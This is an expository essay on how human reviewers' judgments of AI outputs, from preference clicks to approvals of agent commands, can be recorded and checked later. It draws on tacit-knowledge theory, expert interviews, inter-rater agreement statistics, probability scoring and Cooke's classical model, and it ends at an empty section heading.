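# Recording Human Reviewers' Judgment of AI Outputs So That It Can Be Checked Later

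## Unrecorded judgment in the review of AI outputs

In human review of AI outputs, people judge what an AI system has written or is about to do. Developers use these judgments to train models, to measure how well and how safely the models perform, and to decide whether a particular action may go ahead. The reviewers range from crowd workers paid by the hour to psychiatrists and software engineers. They usually record only a click on the better of two answers, a number from one to five, or a yes or no. Such a recorded outcome is a verdict. Reviewers mostly do not record the considerations that led to it.

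Reviewers often sense that an answer is wrong before they can say why. If the record contains only a click, nobody can later check whether the reviewer had noticed a real problem or had stopped reading. Asking for more detail is also risky, because reviewers who must fill in a form may start to look for whatever fits its fields.

### Where reviewers sit and what they leave behind

Much of the work consists of preference comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training a language model to match human wishes, a reviewer sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The interface can be bare. Annotators for *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data, marked each comparison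 as a win for A, a win for B, or a tie. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots that remember them, offered a five-point scale from “A much better” to “B much better” and an optional box for notes.

Reviewers also grade model outputs in evaluations, the tests developers use to compare models. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians from HealthBench, a large test of how models answer health questions. Each entry consists of a conversation, a reply, one written criterion and the physician's grade, "met" or "not met". An outsider can see which question the physician was answering, but the entry doesn't record why the physician found the criterion unmet.

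Approvals of agents' actions leave the least record of a reviewer's judgment. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, for instance by running commands on a programmer's computer, and many agents stop to ask permission first. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Nearly half of active command-line users had also written rules that approve some shell commands in advance, so those commands get no individual verdict.

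Such a log does not show whether someone approved an action because they had checked it or because they wanted to get on with their work. To find out how much checking goes on, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, the gap is very wide. Since August 2026 the classifier has reviewed actions by default for most individual and team subscribers, and the human decides mainly when the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent or the agent asks for approval.

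A reviewer can judge an AI output carefully and leave little record of why. In an invented example, a parent tells a health chatbot that their two-year-old has had a fever since the morning, is drinking less than usual and “isn't really herself”. The chatbot answers warmly, gives a correct dose of a common medicine and suggests calling a doctor if the fever has not gone in three days. A clinician reviewing conversations for the developer hesitates over the reply, then marks it unsafe. The developer's record contains only a conversation number, the clinician's ID, a time and the word “unsafe”. An engineer who opens the file a month later cannot tell whether the clinician objected to the three-day wait, the soothing tone or the chatbot's failure to ask a question.

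### Tacit knowledge

The clinician's verdict may be a tacit judgment, which a person can make reliably but cannot fully put into words. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that “we can know more than we can tell”. For example, people can recognise a familiar face among thousands without being able to say how.

In a 1962 article, Polanyi had already described how people rely on particulars, such as the features of a face, to attend to the whole, which gives those particulars their meaning. People can name what they attend to directly, but they are “uncertain, or entirely ignorant” of the particulars they merely rely on, and turning their whole attention to one particular destroys its meaning. On this account, a clinician who has to highlight the unsafe sentence in the fever reply may well find that no sentence looks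 unsafe when read alone.

The sociologist Harry Collins later asked what exactly stands in the way of telling. Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), separates three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge covers things that people could describe if someone made the effort. They stay unsaid because somebody is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the listener needs to know.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, like balancing on a bicycle. The rider cannot explain it, but science could in principle.
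- Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society and knowing its ways.

Only collective tacit knowledge resists explanation altogether, and Collins qualifies even this in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* with “as far as we can foresee”. The physician Stephen Henry gives medical examples of each kind in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties*. In the relational example, a doctor who is running late fails to notice that the patient is annoyed. In the somatic example, a patient cannot feel the slight changes in body temperature that bring on a rash. In the collective example, another patient finds a new doctor kinder than the last one, a judgment that draws on a shared sense of what counts as kindness in a doctor.

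Any of this could explain the word “unsafe”. Perhaps the clinician noticed that the chatbot never asked how much the child was drinking, and would have mentioned it to anyone who asked. Perhaps years of treating sick children had taught the clinician to recognise listlessness, and the parent's phrase triggered that recognition. The clinician may also have sensed that a worried parent would hear “three days” as permission to wait, which takes knowledge of how parents interpret what they are told. Introspection will not separate these explanations, because Collins holds that the three kinds mostly occur together and feel the same to the person who has them.

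The division is somewhat encouraging for anyone designing a record, because capturing relational knowledge takes little more than a good question at the right moment. Henry and colleagues filmed routine clinic visits and then interviewed the doctors and patients about the recordings. Most of the comments concerned relational knowledge, in this case things that people had failed to notice during the visit. Interviews collect only what people manage to say, so the finding does not show how much remained unsaid. Researchers can estimate that remainder in other ways, such as fitting statistical models to a reviewer's past verdicts.

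### When an unexplained judgment deserves trust

A judgment that a person cannot explain may be expert perception or it may be worthless. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein worked out how to tell which is more likely. Kahneman had spent a career demonstrating errors of intuition, while Klein had studied the skill of fire commanders. They expected to disagree but report that they mostly agreed. They share Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a person notices a cue in the situation and recalls the answer from memory.

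Two conditions follow from this. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A fire commander who senses that a building is about to collapse has worked under both conditions, but someone who predicts the price of a single share has not, however experienced they are. In a later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe it as a settled consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. Kahneman and Klein conclude that people cannot tell a sound intuition from a faulty one by how it feels, so a reviewer's confidence on its own is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

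Review tasks differ considerably in how well they meet the two conditions. Comparing two computer programs can meet them if someone runs the programs and tells the reviewer what happened. Comparing two pieces of personal advice rarely does, because the reviewer gets no feedback after choosing. Permission prompts meet the conditions only in part. What a command does is highly regular, but if dangerous commands are rare, careless approval usually does no harm, so reviewers learn from experience to approve. In Anthropic's test, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after fifty or more prompts.

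The fever reply is harder to classify. Kahneman and Klein count medicine among the environments of fairly high validity, and a clinician who has treated many feverish children has seen how their illnesses turned out. But judging a chatbot's reply is a different task, because the clinician has only three lines of typing about the child and never learns what happened to her. Kahneman and Klein call skill in some of a professional's tasks but not others “fractionated expertise”, and they regard it as the rule. In mental health, the conditions for sound judgment are probably worse. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* that the consequences of a reply unfold over months or years, and that the same reply may help one user and harm another.

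Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who seemed to be good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He tested his predictions by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, which spread the disease and made the predictions come true. Reviewers face a milder version of this problem when a company scores them against gold labels, which are verdicts it treats as correct. This feedback is quick and clear, but it trains reviewers to predict the gold label, so diligent reviewers will learn any mistakes in the labels.

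### Agreement, repetition, validity and audit

Since most review tasks send back no outcome, developers usually fall back on asking whether reviewers agree. Raw percentages flatter here. Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, each flags 20 as unsafe, and they give the same verdict on 80:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| A flags | 10 | 10 |
| A passes | 10 | 70 |

Two people who flagged a fifth of the outputs at random would also agree most of the time. Both would flag an output with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both would pass it with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which makes a chance agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the reviewers covered:

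κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If each reviewer had flagged 50 outputs, chance agreement would have been 0.50, and the same 80 matches would have produced a kappa of 0.60. *TaP* reports agreement of nearly 80% among its human annotators, but that figure means little unless we also know how often they chose each option. The effect appears in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), where ten physicians judged whether models' answers were correct. Raw agreement averaged 84.1% and kappa 0.612, and the gap between them was widest for the two models whose answers were right only about one time in seven, because judges who reject nearly everything will often agree by chance.

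Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of reviewers, to rating scales and to data with gaps. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) takes its cut-offs from Krippendorff, counting 0.80 and above as reliable and anything under 0.67 as unreliable.

Reviewers can disagree because they apply different standards, even when they are all careful. Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to mental health prompts after a 90-minute joint calibration session. On one factor, whether the reply made clear the limits of what an AI can do, alpha was −0.203, worse than chance. One psychiatrist had given 332 of the replies the same score, a 2 out of 5. In an interview, this psychiatrist explained that only replies that openly reminded the user that they came from an AI, and not from a professional, had earned a high score. Another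 psychiatrist had been satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and pointed to professional help. Both standards are defensible, but the scores did not record them, and the 332 identical scores could be mistaken for inattention.

Few projects check whether a reviewer gives the same verdict on the same item at a later date (repeat consistency). In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden, and preferred the same reply in 51 of them (68%). They kept their preference in 34 of the 46 comparisons they had first marked “much better”. For those marked “slightly better”, they did so in 17 of 29, which is not far from the 50% expected by chance. Ten people are too few to establish the rate, but the result fits a finding in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026)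 that one annotator in an existing dataset had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

Disagreement between reviewers is hard to interpret unless some of them grade the same case more than once. Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation in the grades to differences in strictness between physicians and 15.8% to the criterion being graded. Neither factor explained the other 81.8%. No physician graded a case twice, so we can't tell how much of that remainder comes from physicians disagreeing with one another and how much from individual physicians being inconsistent. Some of the disagreement comes from missing information or ambiguous wording. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases with those problems, compared with 13.2% of cases where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% of cases with only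 genuine medical ambiguity. A fuller account of the child might therefore improve agreement on the fever reply more than further instructions to the clinicians would.

Validity is the match between verdicts and what the developer wants to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative". This person will pass every test of repeat consistency while measuring something else. Auditability, finally, is whether another person can reconstruct and test the judgment from its record. The psychiatrist's row of 2s was not auditable until somebody asked about it. Auditability is particularly important where the law requires a firm to document its review.

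These qualities do not increase together. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, which flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the prompts. The more consistent half rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Careful people may see more harm, but the difference could also be partly an effect of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

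A developer could make the clinicians in the fever case agree almost perfectly by ruling that a reply is unsafe only if it states a wrong dose. Each clinician would give the same verdict a month later, and an auditor could check every verdict against the text, but the reply about the two-year-old would pass because it states no wrong dose.

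## Interviewing experts about the cues they use

A developer who wants a better rule than "no wrong dose" has to find out what the clinician noticed in the fever reply. Psychologists have a family of methods for this called cognitive task analysis, which uses interviews, observation and documents to uncover the cues and decisions behind skilled work that an onlooker cannot see. One of these methods, the critical decision method, is an interview about a real event. Psychologist Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 during a project with fireground commanders for the US Army, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Klein's website.

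### One incident, several passes

The method treats skilled intuition as recognition, as Kahneman and Klein later did. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, report that experienced people rarely describe weighing one option against another. Once they see a situation as typical, they know what to aim for, which cues to watch, what to expect and what to try first. A commander who sees that a fire in a laundry chute has spread through the top floor calls a second alarm. Someone who decides like this has no chain of reasoning to recite, so a plain "why?" may not get far. The interviewer goes over one event several times instead:

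1. **Choose an incident.** It should be real, usually from the past three months, and one in which a less experienced person might have failed. Mistakes are also useful.
2. **Hear the story.** The expert tells it from start to finish, with as few interruptions as possible.
3. **Build a timeline.** The two of them work out what happened when, and what the expert knew at each point. Going over the events again also brings back details.
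4. **Probe for cues.** The interviewer stops wherever the expert's understanding changed or another action was possible, and asks what the expert saw or heard. One firefighter had judged the heat of a fire from the colour of its smoke.
5. **Ask about a novice.** What might someone with less experience have done here, and what would they have missed?
6. **Change the facts.** The interviewer asks what would have led to a different decision, or what would have happened if nobody had acted.

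*Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) includes a shorter version as a fill-in form and a list of general questions about expertise. One question is about a time when the expert noticed something others missed, and whether the expert was right. Hoffman also describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by counting the floors she could see on downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, no pilot would take off before the afternoon. She could state this rule, although no official procedure would contain it. In Collins's terms, it was relational knowledge.

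Applied to the fever reply, the interview might go like this (the answers are invented):

| Question | The clinician's answer |
|---|---|
| What did you notice first? | "Isn't really herself", right after "drinking less" |
| What did you expect the chatbot to do? | Ask how much she was drinking and whether she was hard to wake |
| What might a new reviewer have missed? | They would have checked the dose, found it correct and passed the reply |
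| What would have changed your verdict? | The same reply about a child who was playing and drinking normally |

The engineer now knows that the clinician objected to a missing question. The last answer is especially useful because the developer can test it by rewriting the parent's message so that the child is playing and drinking, slipping the new conversation into the clinician's queue, and seeing whether the verdict changes.

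The method works less well in some ways for AI review. Klein and MacGregor found that people remembered critical incidents well even after a year, because lives had sometimes been at stake and they had talked the events over since. A reviewer who grades replies all day is unlikely to remember any one of them for that long. Unlike a fire, the exact text can be shown again, but the clinician may then judge it afresh and report the new reasons as the old ones. The outcome of a fire is also known, but if the clinician never learns what happened to the child, they can't say whether their judgment was right.

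The choice of incidents adds another bias. Klein and MacGregor warn that experts tend to pick vivid or recent events, and a programmer asked for a memorable permission prompt is unlikely to mention the hundreds approved without thinking. The analyst also strongly influences the result. Klein and MacGregor call their own analysis of decision points "largely inferential", so a second analyst might extract a different list of cues from the same tape.

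### What nurses and surgeons leave out

The best-known application concerns nurses in neonatal intensive care, some of whom could tell that a premature baby was developing an infection before tests confirmed it. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993), in *Critical Decision Method*, let such nurses recount incidents freely, then took them through the probes. The interviews yielded 70 cues, 25 of which did not appear in the medical literature. A checklist compiled from textbooks would therefore have missed more than a third of the cues the nurses described.

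A cue that is missing from the literature may still be a bad cue. Interviews of this kind mostly collect cases in which experience helped, so they can't show how often the same signs appear in healthy babies. To find that out, someone would have to record the signs in every baby on the ward and compare them with later diagnoses. The study is also weaker evidence for the probes than a widely read review by David Feldon suggested. Feldon had written that the interviewers urged the nurses from the start to be specific, but he withdrew that sentence in *Erratum* (Feldon, 2007) because the nurses had received no guidance on how much detail to give. Some of what the probes added might have come out earlier if anyone had asked for more detail.

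The meaning of a cue can also depend on other cues. *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes a disease that destroys part of a newborn's bowel and kills 20 to 40% of the babies who develop it. The early signs are easy to mistake for an immature digestive system. Some suggest trouble only when they occur together, so a plain list of cues would leave out the combinations, which matter most. This could also apply to the fever reply, since a three-day wait may be acceptable for most children but not for one who is drinking less and seems unlike herself.

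*The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* compares how ten trauma surgeons explained placing an emergency shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged vessel. Four described it from memory, five with instruments and visual aids in front of them, and one, chosen at random, was interviewed using cognitive task analysis. The surgeons who worked from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. The interview produced a more accurate and complete description than the other surgeons gave.

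Because the interview group had only one surgeon, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person. An eleventh surgeon approved the protocol from the interview, and to the extent that this protocol was also the scoring standard, the other surgeons lost marks for not matching the method being tested. *Critical design choices in healthcare simulation education* (2023) nevertheless gives a similar figure as a general finding: clinicians who teach recall only about 30% of their automated decisions and strategies. It is plausible that experts omit much of what they do, and this fits Feldon's conclusion in *Implications of research on expertise for curriculum and pedagogy* (2007) that experts' free recall brings errors as well as omissions into teaching. The exact percentage is less trustworthy and may not hold for people who review chatbots.

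Stronger evidence comes from studies of whether the extra material helps anyone. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis*, a research centre's wiki page, quotes a review by Clark and colleagues that describes several. In one, new doctors learned to insert a catheter into a central vein. Half heard a lecture based on interviews with two experts, and half heard an expert explain the procedure from memory. Both groups had equal time for questions and practice. When they later treated patients, the first group needed fewer needle insertions, less help and less time. In another study, technicians whose course drew on such interviews solved more than twice as many radar faults as those who took the old course, though the new course may have been better in other ways too. These results suggest that the interviews recover useful knowledge. They do not show how much the experts still leave out, and trainees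 can fill gaps through practice that someone applying a written rule could not.

Interviewing experts about their cues is slow. The 2026 *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* advises developers of surgical skill tests to interview experts, typically more than 15, over three to six months. For *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, Militello, Salwei and colleagues interviewed 102 anaesthetists after simulated emergencies and had trouble keeping the interviews consistent across a large, scattered team. According to *Cognitive Task Analysis*, a guide from the US health research agency AHRQ, some people also find it hard to convey how they think, and coaching them can bias the data. Interviewing experts about every verdict would take too long, so a developer who uses the method has to interview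 a few and turn what they say into instructions for everyone else.

### From interviews to an AI judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, used this method on AI models' answers to questions about news and politics. They wanted an AI judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a human reviewer, to apply the standards of journalists, intelligence analysts and policy experts.

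The interviewers began with senior practitioners, chosen from different sides of political and professional divides. In several hundred hours of interviews across several fields, they showed experts actual AI outputs and asked about cues, comparisons and counterfactuals, using a procedure adapted from Klein's work. The experts tended to decide first what kind of answer the question called for, then look at how the model had handled the question's premises, then check for marks of quality particular to the field, and only then judge the output as a whole.

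A small in-house group turned the transcripts into "editorial standards" and revised them until outside experts could apply them consistently. The standards for neutrality form a flowchart that starts with the type of question. If a user asks for the case for one side of a debate, a one-sided answer counts as neutral and a refusal counts as a failure. If the question contains a false premise, the model should correct it without overcorrecting.

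Two experts who had not helped to write the standards then labelled each set of outputs independently, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The results served as gold labels. Goldfarb and colleagues repeatedly revised the AI judge's instructions to match one set of gold labels, then tested it on another that it had not seen. On these test sets, of about 100 to 160 items each, they report the following:

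| Judgment | Agreement between the two experts (Krippendorff's alpha, with 95% interval) | AI judge against gold labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 (0.76 to 0.89) | 0.81 |
| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 (0.52 to 0.83) | 0.97 |
| Answer is neutral | 0.72 (0.60 to 0.83) | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.78) | 0.79 |

F1 combines how often the judge's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. F1 does not correct for chance, so readers cannot compare the two columns directly. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, only the agreement on type of source is clearly reliable. The figures for state control and neutrality are just above the minimum of 0.67, but their intervals extend well below it. The figure for political lean is below the minimum.

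All the authors work for Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of this kind. They argue that AI developers cannot credibly grade their own products, and the same reasoning applies to a company that tests its own method. They concede that an equally qualified panel might have produced different standards. With two experts per set, high agreement shows that this pair could follow the instructions. That is useful to know, but it is little evidence of whether the instructions capture what good journalists notice.

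Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, to build judges of source quality without expert help. On spotting bad sources, the expert-guided judge reached a kappa of 0.79 against the experts, while the other two reached 0.30 and 0.03. The agents had received only a brief task description and some examples, had one chance to revise their work and had seen no gold labels. Each made up its own scale from 1 to 5. They also weren't given the experts' definition of a "bad" source, which included commercial content and state-controlled outlets. The comparison shows that a model doesn't arrive at Forum AI's definitions unprompted, but not whether the interviews, the written standards or the roughly 230 labelled examples used for calibration made the difference. Testing a judge that received the labels but not the standards would have helped to separate their effects.

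Even the expert-guided judge did less well on whole answers. It ranked individual sources much as the experts did (a correlation of 0.76), but the correlation fell to 0.37 when Goldfarb and colleagues averaged the scores of all the sources in an answer. The judge's score for an answer was off by an average of 12.8 points out of 100. It is therefore a weak guide to whether a particular answer is well sourced.

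Goldfarb and colleagues do not report how well the experts agreed before they had any standards, which is the most important missing number. The nearest substitute comes from the same team's companion paper, *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), where agreement on the type of source rose from 0.74 under the first draft of the guidelines to 0.82 under the refined version. That increase measures only the benefit of revising existing guidelines. Telling a scholarly source from a commercial one is a fairly ordinary task, and experts might have come close to 0.74 with just the names of the six categories. There is no earlier figure for neutrality, where the interviews probably mattered more.

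In the companion paper, experts who checked whether individual claims were true reached an alpha of only 0.39, although they too had written standards. The experts had recorded their reasoning, so Wilde and colleagues could see that most of the disagreement concerned how strictly to apply the standard. For example, careful people can differ over how much evidence "most" requires in the claim that "most states" openly see a serious legitimacy problem in the structure of the UN Security Council.

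Cues that experts use can also be left out of the score. The source-quality score in *NewsBench* depends only on the type of source and whether a state controls it. An invented journal article currently loses no points for being invented, though a senior editor would be unlikely to overlook the fabrication. Wilde and colleagues plan to add deductions for fabricated sources in a later version.

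## Recording a judgment as a probability and scoring it

An interview can bring out what the clinician noticed in the fever reply, but it can't show whether the clinician was right to worry. To check that, the developer can ask the clinician for the probability of a defined later event that would count for or against the verdict, for instance "80% that at least two of three paediatricians, who see the conversation but not my verdict, will find a serious error in the reply". Once the paediatricians have answered, anyone can score the forecast.

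Reviewers have to state the probability as a number, because people interpret words like "probably" differently. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that a plan to invade Cuba had "a fair chance of success". The officer who wrote the report meant that the odds were not good, but Kennedy thought they were favourable.

The reviewer also has to write down the probability when making the judgment. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, a commentary on a comparison of forecasting methods, discusses a study in which people read intelligence reports and estimated the probabilities the reports implied. Their estimates correlated strongly with their own forecasts of the same events. Similarly, an engineer who reads "unsafe" in a log and tries to work out how sure the clinician was may record the engineer's own opinion instead.

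### The Brier score

The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probability and what happened:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Here f is the probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A clinician who writes 80% scores 0.04 if the panel finds a serious error and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who writes 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Squaring the distance between f and o gives the clinician the lowest expected score when they write the probability they believe. Suppose they believe the probability is 70%. Their expected score for writing f is 0.7 × (1 − f)² + 0.3 × f², which is 0.21 if they write 70%, 0.25 if they write 50% and 0.30 if they write 100%. For any belief p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², which is smallest when f equals p. If the penalty were the plain distance between f and o, the same clinician would expect 0.42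 for writing 70% and only 0.30 for writing 100%, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities give the best expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a paper on training language models to state their uncertainty, gives the log loss as perhaps the most familiar example. The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a forecaster who was 100% sure and wrong receives an infinite penalty. A proper rule does not guarantee honesty in practice. A reviewer who expects blame for missed errors but not for false alarms may still overstate the probability of an error, and a prize for the single best score encourages reviewers to give more extreme probabilities than they believe.

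In this invented example, two reviewers state the probability that a later panel will find a serious error in each of five replies:

| Reply | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Serious error found? | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 100% | Yes | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | No | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 20% | 10% | No | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 30% | 0% | No | 0.09 | 0.00 |
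| Average | | | | 0.124 | 0.166 |

With only a "safe" or "unsafe" button, A and B would have left identical records of four correct verdicts out of five. The probabilities show that B was much more confident in the wrong verdict. But if the panel had found an error in reply 3, A would have averaged 0.084 and B 0.006. Five replies are far too few for ranking reviewers, because a single outcome can change who scores better.

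### Analysts who wrote down their odds

Professionals can state probabilities well in their ordinary work. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts had made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten, such as 1/10 for a country launching an offensive war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened.

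The average Brier score was 0.074. On its own, this figure is hard to interpret, because events that almost always or almost never happen are easy to forecast. Mandel and Barnes therefore split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. Someone who knew that overall frequency and gave it as every forecast would have scored 0.240. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Calibration measures how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so when a well-calibrated analyst gives events a probability of 9/10, nine in ten of them happen. To calculate calibration error, Mandel and Barnes grouped the forecasts by stated probability, squared the difference between that probability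 and the frequency of events in each group, and averaged the results over all the forecasts.

The analysts were somewhat too cautious. Replacing their numbers with more extreme ones, such as 9/10 for 7.5/10, reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose and tested this correction on the same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They advise other organisations to study their own forecasts first. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they converted the verbal probabilities in 2,013 forecasts into numbers and again found that the forecasts were well calibrated but underconfident.

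These results may not carry over to people who review AI outputs quickly and alone. The analysts consulted colleagues, and their managers reviewed each forecast, so the scores reflect the organisation's performance more than that of individual analysts. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend forecasts to sceptical readers may have made the analysts careful, and a crowd worker comparing two chatbot replies doesn't have to do that.

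Calibration also takes many outcomes to measure. Suppose a reviewer gives each of 20 replies a 90% chance of containing a serious error, and the panel finds serious errors in 16. A perfectly calibrated reviewer would see 16 or fewer about 13% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

The evidence that people can improve comes mainly from a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 participants on 199 events over two years. Forecasters trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate, as were those who worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. According to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis research finds*, the teams did about 10% better than people working alone.

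Individual skill was surprisingly consistent over time, so past scores helped to identify people whose later forecasts deserved trust. It is less clear that scoring people makes them better forecasters, because the tournament had no unscored group for comparison. The participants were above average in intelligence and political knowledge, and they forecast public events with clear outcomes. A developer could easily copy the training, but would have to supply the outcomes against which to score reviewers' judgments.

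### Cooke's classical model

When several experts give different numbers, the developer has to decide how much weight to give each one. Roger Cooke's classical model tests the experts on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will learn later but the experts don't know when they reply. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) describes the procedure, which works with quantities instead of yes-or-no events.

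A seed question for clinicians who review chatbots might be "Of 100 replies about childhood fever that a hospital team checked last year, in how many did the team find a serious error?" Each expert gives three values and thinks the true number has a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. An expert who answers 6, 15 and 40 has divided the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the true number is 22, it falls in the third interval.

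**Calibration score.** Over 20 seed questions, the true answers should fall into the four intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Suppose that for one expert they fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 times, so that eight answers lie outside a range that should have missed only two. Cooke measures the mismatch with

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

where N is the number of seeds, sᵢ is the share of answers that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the share that should have. For this expert,

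2 × 20 × [2 × 0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.05) + 2 × 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.45)] ≈ 12.4

Cooke's calibration score is a p-value, the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, so the score here is about 0.006. An expert whose answers fell 1, 8, 10 and 1 times would score about 0.97.

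Experts could stay calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also calculates an **information score**, which measures how much each expert narrows down the answer compared with a background distribution, often a flat one. With a flat background, the score for one question is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ), where rᵢ is the share of the whole range that interval i covers. If the range runs from 0 to 100, the answers 6, 15 and 40 score about 0.86. The answers 5, 50 and 95 score zero because they spread the probability evenly across the range.

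An expert's weight is their average information score multiplied by their calibration score. Even if the overconfident expert's answers were three times as informative as those of the expert who scored 0.97, the overconfident expert would get less than 2% of the combined weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight, and Cooke sets the cut-off where the combined panel does best on the seed questions. The panel's answer is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

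Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) say the classical model was a key support for decisions during the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat, and list uses in aviation safety and public health. Testing experts in this way seems necessary, because fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate in the 33 studies reviewed in Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*.

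Testing whether the weights improve the panel's answers is harder, because the true answers to the questions of interest seldom become known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used the seed questions as a substitute. In each of the 33 studies, they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested the panel on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 0.001.

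Performance-weighted panels had the advantage because their answers were narrower. On seed questions that had not been used to set the weights, they gave about twice as much information as equally weighted panels but were somewhat less well calibrated, so a developer who mainly fears overconfidence could reasonably prefer equal weights. The result also depends on what share of the seed questions is used to set the weights. Averaged over all training set sizes, performance weights did better in 23 studies. With only 20% of the seed questions used for training, they did better in 19, a result that could easily be due to chance. Colson and Cooke give good reasons for using 80%, but many studies had ten seed questions, which left only two for each test.

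They also object to judging experts by adding up scores for separate events, as the Brier score does. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a coin gets the same total, an average of 0.25 per toss, whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time. Splitting the Brier score into its parts addresses the objection, because the 0.25 is all uncertainty with 50 heads and all calibration error with 100.

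### When experts see one another's reasons

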